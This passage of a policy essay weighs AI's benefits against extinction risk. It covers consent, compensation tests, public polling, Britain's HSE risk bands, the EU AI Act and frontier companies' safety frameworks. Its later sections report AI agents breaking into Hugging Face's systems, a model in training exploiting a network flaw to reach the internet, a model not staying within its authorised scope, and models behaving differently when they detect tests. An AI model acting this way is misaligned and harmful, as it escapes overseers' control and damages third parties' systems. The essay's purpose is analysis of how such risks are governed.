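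Governments could extend the pause by requiring every company to take part, but they may not want to. The US Treasury's complaint in Bangkok about the IMF's focus on risks suggests this reluctance. Amodei had already observed in January that opportunity, not risk, was driving many political decisions about AI. A government that thinks this way will mainly see the cures and growth that a delay would postpone. Like the leading company, it may also fear being overtaken during the pause, in its case by a rival country.

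That fear is a reason to refuse a one-country pause, but it can also be a reason to seek an agreement. In the example, if both developers stop for a year, the leader can launch at 6% without being overtaken. Kokotajlo's plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to slow down. Bostrom worries that a permanent worldwide ban would be hard to lift. He sees more promise in a limited deal if the two countries are equally advanced when dangerous systems are close to being built. Both would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, and each might let inspectors check that its biggest data centres were idle.

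## Who bears the risk and who has agreed to it

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If those two governments agreed on how fast to build dangerous AI systems, everyone else would bear whatever risk remained, perhaps without any say in the agreement. They might also benefit less. A planner who considers only the world's total gain will miss both problems.

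### Gains for a few, risk for everyone

Harris said on The Great Simplification that AI offers infinite benefit and infinite risk. The host, Nate Hagens, replied that the "positive infinity is for a tiny fraction of humanity" and the negative infinity is for everyone else. Harris agreed. He expects firms to dismiss their staff and pay five or six AI companies for the same work, so money that used to go to millions of workers would go to those companies.

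Suppose AI makes five people in a country of 100 richer by $1 million a year each, and costs the other 95 people $20,000 a year each. The country as a whole is $3.1 million a year richer, although 95% of its people are worse off. A planner who allows for diminishing marginal utility could judge this a net loss. If the five winners started with $500,000 a year and the others with $40,000, then with log utility the losses are about 12 times as large as the gains. Adding up welfare instead of money therefore takes some account of inequality, but it still lets enough small gains to some people make up for the death of another.

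Hagens's forecast may be too gloomy. Some benefits spread widely, as the smallpox vaccine did, and governments can change the taxes, patents and prices that determine who gets the rest. The risk is also more widely shared than he suggests, since human extinction would kill the owners of AI companies too.

### The compensation test

Economists often judge a change that has winners and losers by a test Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. In the country of 100 people, the five winners could hand over $1.9 million and keep $3.1 million, so AI passes.

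A change passes the compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that if the winners do pay, the test is unnecessary because nobody has lost. If they don't, the losers have little reason to care that the winners could have paid.

The test also fails when the losers die, because the winners can't pay them afterwards. Economists therefore usually price a small risk beforehand, as the roofer's employer does when he offers her a rise. At $14.2 million per statistical life, each person would need $142,000 to accept a 1% risk of death. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost about $1,100 trillion, roughly ten times what the world produces in a year. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about $11 trillion. These sums are too high for poorer countries, where people would accept less money for the same risk,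 but using lower values there has the ugly consequence of making poor people the cheapest to endanger.

Compensation also needs someone to collect the money and pay it out. If an AI brought down the banks and the tax office, a government might owe its citizens a great deal and have no way to pay them. Insurers can compensate people for house fires because few houses burn down in any one year, so the other homeowners' premiums cover the losses. In a global catastrophe, everyone would need to claim at once, and if humanity went extinct, none of the people who had benefited from AI would be left to pay.

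### Whose caution should count

People who agree to weigh benefits against risks, and who agree on every fact about AI, can still want different amounts of it. Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble on growth, and his formula shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that everyone's consumption grows in proportion:

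| Consumption per year today | How long she would run the AI | Extinction risk she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 16.6 years | 15% |
| $20,000 | 11.5 years | 11% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 4.5 years | 4% |
| $80,000 | not at all | 0% |

Each of the four women wants to stop once she consumes about $63,000 a year, because she then values a year of life at ten times her annual consumption. The woman on $80,000 has already passed that point. If the four voted after five years, two would want to stop and two to continue. If each had a veto, the richest could prevent the woman on $20,000 from tripling her income.

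Jones based his formula on American figures, and it stops making sense at low levels of consumption. For people who consume less than about $11,400 a year, it values a year of life at less than a year's consumption. Jones has reason to reject this, since anyone would give up a year's consumption to stay alive and keep consuming. Below about $5,700, the formula implies that people would be better off dead. Most people in the world consume less than $11,400 a year, so the formula gives no usable limit for most of those who would bear the risk.

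The table also uses the same percentage rise for everyone. But if Hagens is right, the people with the best reason to take the risk are the least likely to benefit if it succeeds. The people who run AI companies are rich, so by this formula they should be the most reluctant to risk their lives for higher consumption. They may be hoping for longer lives or influence, or they may think a rival will take the same risk if they don't.

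### Russian roulette with other people's lives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, objects that nobody asked the people at risk for their consent. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty", according to Fortune (2026).

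Bostrom's comparison with an operation doesn't answer Russell, because a surgeon still needs the patient's permission. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations who quotes Coxon, wants AI development to continue, but slowly enough for societies to discuss where they do and don't want it.

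People who use AI may not have consented to its risks, though an AI company might point out that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use its products. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that competition has pushed people and organisations to adopt AI hastily, before they could consider its drawbacks or ask why anyone should build it. They call the result a "Faustian bargain", which societies have made in practice without deciding to. Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao, a mathematician, both use AI in their research.

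Polling also suggests that people use AI without approving of it. In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and only 27% had never used it, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. So at least 28% had used AI and expected it to do more harm than good. Using a chatbot for everyday questions does not mean agreeing to a chance of extinction.

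Klowden and Tao nevertheless think it is too late to reverse the spread of AI. They argue that strict regulation now would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, and leave malicious ones in place. This argument is fair for tools that people already have, but weaker for systems that nobody has built yet, which Russell fears most.

### Hansson's fair exchange

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be endangered by others. If this right were absolute, nobody could drive to work, because every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian. So Hansson allows people to override it when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it. A pedestrian puts up with other people's cars because she may drive too, and because an ambulance can reach her.

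Hansson's test differs from the compensation test, which lets one person's gain make up for another's loss. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 villagers to a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death and earns $5 million a year for shareholders who live elsewhere. The expected loss is a tenth of a life a year, valued at $1.42 million, so the factory easily passes the compensation test. It fails Hansson's test unless the villagers also benefit, perhaps through jobs or a wider system in which other people take risks for their benefit.

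A 1% risk of extinction takes an expected 0.4 years from someone with 40 years left to live. She probably still benefits if AI medicine would add two years to her life, but she only loses if she could never afford the medicine and AI does nothing else for her. On Hansson's view, then, a developer who wants to take this risk has to show that the gains will reach the people it endangers, not just forecast a large total gain.

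The system also has to be fair. Most pedestrians could become drivers, but hardly anyone could train a leading AI model. Hansson doesn't require everyone to impose the same risks on each other, since few people build power stations. But it is hard to call a system fair if a few companies decide how much danger 8 billion people will face, unless those people can influence the decision through their governments.

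His criterion sets no upper limit on the risk, so it is not a threshold view. It could permit a very dangerous project if everyone stood to gain 1,000 healthy years and had a fair say.

### A risk nobody can opt out of

People usually reply to the consent objection that it would forbid far too much. If a power station needed the agreement of everyone downwind, one objector could leave a city without electricity. Refusing to build AI also affects people who never agreed to the refusal, such as a woman with an incurable cancer who might have been saved by the research it prevented.

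Requiring unanimous consent would rule out both building AI and banning it, because among 8 billion people somebody would always object to either one.

People who never consented to the risks of cars or power stations still have some control over them. They can move away, sue for damages or vote for a lower speed limit after the first few deaths. Nobody can move away from a risk of human extinction, and nobody could sue or vote afterwards. Any substitute for individual consent, such as a vote in parliament or a treaty, would have to come before the risk begins. The case for requiring permission in advance is therefore much stronger for extinction risks than for cars.

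Nobody could escape a worldwide ban either. If one country allowed the research, the woman with cancer might travel there for treatment, but under a global ban she would have nowhere to go. Someone who shares Russell's view could reply that a ban doesn't give her cancer, whereas a reckless AI company would put healthy people in danger. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. But a ban does more than fail to help her, because it stops researchers who want to help her.

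A more important difference is that a government can lift a ban. Lifting it would come too late for some patients, but others could still argue for that and win. The lack of consent is therefore a good reason to delay a dangerous project until people have had a chance to decide. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, which would also bind people who had never agreed to it.

It is also unclear who could agree to the risk on everyone's behalf. A parliament can speak for its own voters but not for foreigners. Children and future generations cannot vote anywhere. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might greatly reduce the danger, but many people elsewhere would not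 accept those governments as their representatives.

### What people tell pollsters

A poll can show whether people are likely to consent to a risk, but it doesn't count as their consent. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. In November 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, 37% were more concerned than excited. Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the figure has barely changed since.

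Other American polls suggest opinion of AI is still getting worse. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac's 55% was up from 44%. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. So some people must think AI is good for them but bad for society, much as a student may benefit from joining TikTok and still wish it didn't exist.

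CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, even though most worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They would rather slow AI down, partly because they expect medical breakthroughs and want to stay ahead of China. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the poll on 16–18 September 2026.

Two surveys of Australians got different answers to similar questions. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults on 2–4 October 2025, in which 65% chose the statement that AI "creates more problems than it solves" and 35% chose the opposite. In January 2026, SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. SafeAI, which campaigns for regulation, describes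 this in its summary as "most" Australians, though it is less than half. Opinion probably didn't change that much in under four months. Roy Morgan's two figures add up to 100%, so people who saw both sides apparently had to choose one. A survey that lets people say they are unsure will get smaller numbers for both answers.

Wording also explains part of the gap between countries. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 30 countries about "products and services using artificial intelligence", a phrase that may bring to mind a translation app more readily than a lost job. The survey series appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from a Stanford University institute. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 59% of people worldwide said in 2025 that such products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, while 52% said the products make them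 nervous. At least 11% must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Some of the differences between countries are probably real. Pew Research Center (2025) asked the same question in every country it surveyed, and in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% of Americans in June 2025. Southeast Asian countries are among the most optimistic in the Ipsos series. People whose living standards have risen quickly may expect more from new technology, as Jones's reasoning would suggest, but they may also trust their governments more to control it. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach educated people in cities, who may have more to gain from AI than farmers do.

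Comparing the public with experts is harder still. In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction. We can't compare that share of people with AI researchers' estimates, which are probabilities. Roy Morgan found that 25% of Australians believe AI poses a risk of extinction within 20 years, but the other 75% may include many who think the chance is 1% and would not call that a risk. The audience at the Harvard event answered in probabilities, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several reasons besides self-selection why their answers were much higher than those in the 2023 survey of researchers. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, let people choose from ranges instead of writing a number, and asked more than two years later.

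### The question polls leave out

Someone who holds the threshold view can give either answer when a pollster asks whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose Maya expects AI to do far more good than harm, but would forbid any project with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Tom expects the same benefits but would accept a 10% chance. Both may say the benefits outweigh the risks, but they would disagree about almost every dangerous project. Two people may also say the risks are greater for different reasons, one because she expects to lose her job and the other because she thinks nobody should risk everyone's lives.

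In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten Americans said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation. But people could call both important, so the poll doesn't show how much innovation they would give up for control.

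Economists more often calculate how much risk people should accept than ask them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, considers the highest probability of catastrophe that a well-meaning planner would tolerate in return for faster growth. The Institute for Security and Technology did ask people how much risk they would tolerate, but its respondents were national security experts.

In the closest survey of the public, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which a passenger's risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). The researchers say expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher.

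A 1-in-30-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 270 expected deaths, not far from the 150 or so people who die on commercial flights each year. If the respondents meant that AI should carry no more than this chance of extinction, their limit is about 1.5 million times stricter than the 4.9% that Jones's planner would accept for faster growth. But they may have been thinking of a driverless car or a hospital scanner, for which aviation is a more natural comparison. A risk per flight is also hard to compare with the risk from a technology that everyone lives with all year.

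People who demand aviation-level safety from AI can still be weighing its risks against its benefits. Airline passengers accept a small risk of death because they want to get somewhere, and they might accept a larger one to reach a hospital. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, argues for mandatory safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Noetel (2026) reports that nine in ten Australians say such safeguards would increase their trust in AI, so many of them may be willing to accept AI under certain conditions.

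A pollster could separate the two views by keeping the risk fixed and raising the reward. She could ask whether people would accept a 1% chance of human extinction in return for a cure for cancer, then for 50 more years of healthy life, and then for 1,000. People who refused every time would hold something close to a threshold view, while those who changed their minds would be weighing the risk against the reward. Häggström expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk for the prospect of living to 1,000, but none of these polls included that choice.

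## How companies and regulators combine limits with weighing

British safety regulators refuse some risks whatever the benefits, and weigh the rest against the cost of reducing them. This approach grew out of a public inquiry into a nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who wrote the inquiry's report, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power is tolerable. According to HSE, he thought that public opinion should underlie such judgements, but that the public had too little information to make them.

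### The British framework

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extends the approach to other hazards and sorts risks into three bands:

| One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth |
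| Less than 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

HSE combines limits with weighing because it sees problems with using either alone. Fixed limits can lead officials to regulate for unrealistic worst cases, while cost-benefit analysis sets no upper bound on the risk that anyone may face.

In the middle band, an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a Court of Appeal ruling, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies it to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, HSE counted a death as £1,336,800, so preventing the deaths is worth

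20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684.

Adding the injuries brings the total to £9,283. A planner who only compared costs with benefits would spend up to that much to remove the danger. HSE multiplies this total by a "disproportion factor" that rises with the risk, and it thinks the factor is unlikely to exceed 10 here. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000.

A blast wall that removed the danger for £50,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but HSE could still demand it. At £200,000, the company could probably do without it. Now suppose the workers nearest the explosion faced a 1-in-500 risk of death each year, twice the limit for workers. According to the checklist, cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, so the company would have to make the plant safer or close it, even if the wall cost £50 million.

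The upper limit is less strict than it appears. HSE calls its figures guidelines and allows exceptions, such as for emergency crews who briefly face an intolerable risk to save lives. It also admits that its limits "rarely bite". Almost nobody reaches them, so keeping them in place imposes little burden. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died at work, as did about 1 in 21,000 in construction.

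Officials also weigh costs and benefits when they set the limits. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the accident is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. It based this on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE also supports the continuing ban on the cancer-causing chemical 2-naphthylamine, partly because alternatives exist and controlling the danger would take disproportionate effort. Once officials have set a limit, a company normally can't reopen the question by showing that its factory is unusually profitable.

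HSE wrote these rules for workplaces, and they imply very different limits on the risk of human extinction. A 1% annual risk of extinction, which Jones uses in his model, would expose everyone to 100 times the limit for the public. That limit would permit an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. The rule for accidents with many deaths is far stricter. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, once in 5,000 years for 50 deaths becomes once in 800 billion years for 8 billion. HSE warns that this rule may not be valid even for a burst dam, so a regulator who copied the British framework would still have to choose a limit for AI.

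### European law and the Seoul commitments

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans the practices it considers most risky. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet, even if they can show that the database would catch thieves. But lawmakers considered benefits when they wrote the bans. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack.

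Inspectors can mostly enforce these bans without estimating a probability. They have to find out what a system does, which is much easier than finding out how likely it is to cause a disaster. But such bans work only for harmful uses that lawmakers can describe in advance.

The Act's "high-risk" category, one level below the bans, includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their providers will have to reduce the risks as far as is technically feasible and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so in many cases the provider judges first and public authorities can challenge that judgement. The Act explicitly counts benefits at an earlier stage, when the European Commission considers changing the list of high-risk uses. It must then consider, among other factors, how much good a system is likely to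 do.

The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules. Companies can follow a Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them when deciding whether to go ahead with a model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must assess risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies compare their risk estimates with measurable tiers defined beforehand.

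This commitment doesn't mention benefits, but the company writes the criteria and may choose lenient ones if it expects great benefits. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) limits this freedom somewhat. It says that companies will often need safety measures that are at least state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones. The Commission can also check companies' work by demanding information and obtaining access to models, and it can order recalls. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

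The promises companies made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul sound stricter. The UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would publish the thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their pledge "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

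The pledge makes no exception for large benefits, so on paper it is a clear case of the threshold view. But it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so one that wanted to release a model just above its threshold could arguably comply with the pledge by raising the threshold first.

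### The companies' own frameworks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes frameworks from at least 11 companies. The largest developers' frameworks usually describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough to prevent misuse.

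Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the newer version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, "provided that overall risk levels do not increase", as The Decoder puts it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would announce such a change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's. OpenAI also expects great benefits from some of the capabilities it treats as dangerous.

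Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to make a firmer promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this promise so as not to slow its development. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since October 2024, the older policy had already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

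Google DeepMind and Meta made similar allowances in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. This rule might not apply if a rival had already released a model that enabled the same attack, because Meta's model would arguably not be unique.

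People who weigh benefits against risks can defend these clauses by arguing, as opponents of a pause usually do, that stopping achieves little if a careless rival carries on. Under a limit on total risk, however, a rival's recklessness would leave less of the allowed risk for everyone else and so give them a reason to be more careful, whereas under the companies' clauses it can be a reason to be less careful. Once one company has relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own.

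All four companies make the final decision themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Britain's chemical companies also assess their own plants, but they can't change HSE's limits, and HSE can reject their conclusions.

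### OpenAI's limits in 2026

OpenAI's framework was first seriously tested in July 2026, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have met the framework's Critical criteria for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, noting that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about this. If the critics were right, the model had reached the level at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development, and those safeguards had not contained it.

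OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. In August it said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model was that capable.

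OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced further restrictions on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not resume paused work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

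On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first at the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities in this field.

In practice, "Critical" works more like HSE's middle band than its top band, where a company has to stop, because OpenAI may continue if it adds enough safeguards. Astra's release was therefore consistent with the framework if the restrictions work. It's less clear whether the release would have broken the older promise not to release anything above medium risk. That promise applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI could have argued that a model that refuses to help hackers poses only a medium risk.

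OpenAI stopped again later in September, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI was still citing Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

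The shelved release is the best evidence that OpenAI can keep to its limits, since the company gave up a product it was almost ready to sell. But we don't know whether it shelved the release because of a limit. OpenAI had recently suffered several embarrassing incidents, and it might have made the same decision just by weighing likely sales against the damage from another incident.

The limits were also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, before it classified Astra. The changes OpenAI has described so far would make the rules stricter. For example, a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from training to internal use, and another before its release.

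### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had given itself more freedom to continue in February, but on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

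By Amodei's own account, then, Anthropic waited even though its lead over its American rivals was probably small. Its policy no longer required a pause in that situation, so the company seems to have chosen to wait and could choose differently next time.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Its products also kept arriving on schedule. The article reports that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in documents it filed in October, before selling shares to the public. It concludes that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in such a document could lead to legal trouble. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives Anthropic more credit, because moving researchers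 away from more capable models is also a sacrifice.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. The distinction can be hard to draw, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to customers.

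### Measuring the risk

A limit binds a company only if someone can tell when the company has reached it. Nobody can count catastrophes caused by AI the way Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can count how many builders die each year. Companies therefore limit something they can test, such as whether a model finds unknown software flaws without help.

HSE does the same with many chemicals. It often can't tell how likely a given exposure is to cause cancer, so it limits the chemical's concentration in the air. For some of the most dangerous substances, it sets the maximum at the level that is reasonably practicable in the workplaces where control is hardest. The limit, though fixed, therefore partly reflects what industry can afford. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" could work the same way for AI if the safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient are the ones it knows how to build.

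An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in December that "measuring alignment is difficult". Fixed tests also cover only dangers that researchers already know about. OpenAI now combines such tests with monitoring of real work and with AI agents that look for bad behaviour. Monitoring helps only where a company uses it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July.

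Other dangerous industries use safety cases, in which a company must present structured evidence that its system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

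### Paying for a stop

Even a company that knows it has reached its limit has to accept the losses that come with stopping. OpenAI has reduced the technical difficulty of stopping. According to ITHome, the company built a control system that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The system makes stopping faster but does not remove those losses.

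Suppose a six-week pause costs a company $2 billion, including $1.5 billion from customers moving to rivals. If a law makes every company pause, no rival gains those customers and the cost falls to $500 million. A company might keep to a limit that costs $500 million but break one that costs $2 billion. On 30 November, OpenAI used similar reasoning when it proposed common limits. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI wants every leading developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones.

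OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing human control of the future. This is close to Jonas's rule against staking humanity's existence, and it makes no exception for benefits. To apply its own limit, OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may indicate how capable a model is but not whether people can control it, so OpenAI wants developers to prove first that they can monitor their models well enough.

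HSE's limits apply to all employers, so a factory that obeys them doesn't lose customers to a British rival that ignores them. Inspectors can also visit the factory. An inspector at Anthropic could check computing records to see when training began, which would answer one of Tech Trenches' objections. She would find it much harder to judge whether the model was safe enough to train, because she would probably have to rely on the same tests as the company.
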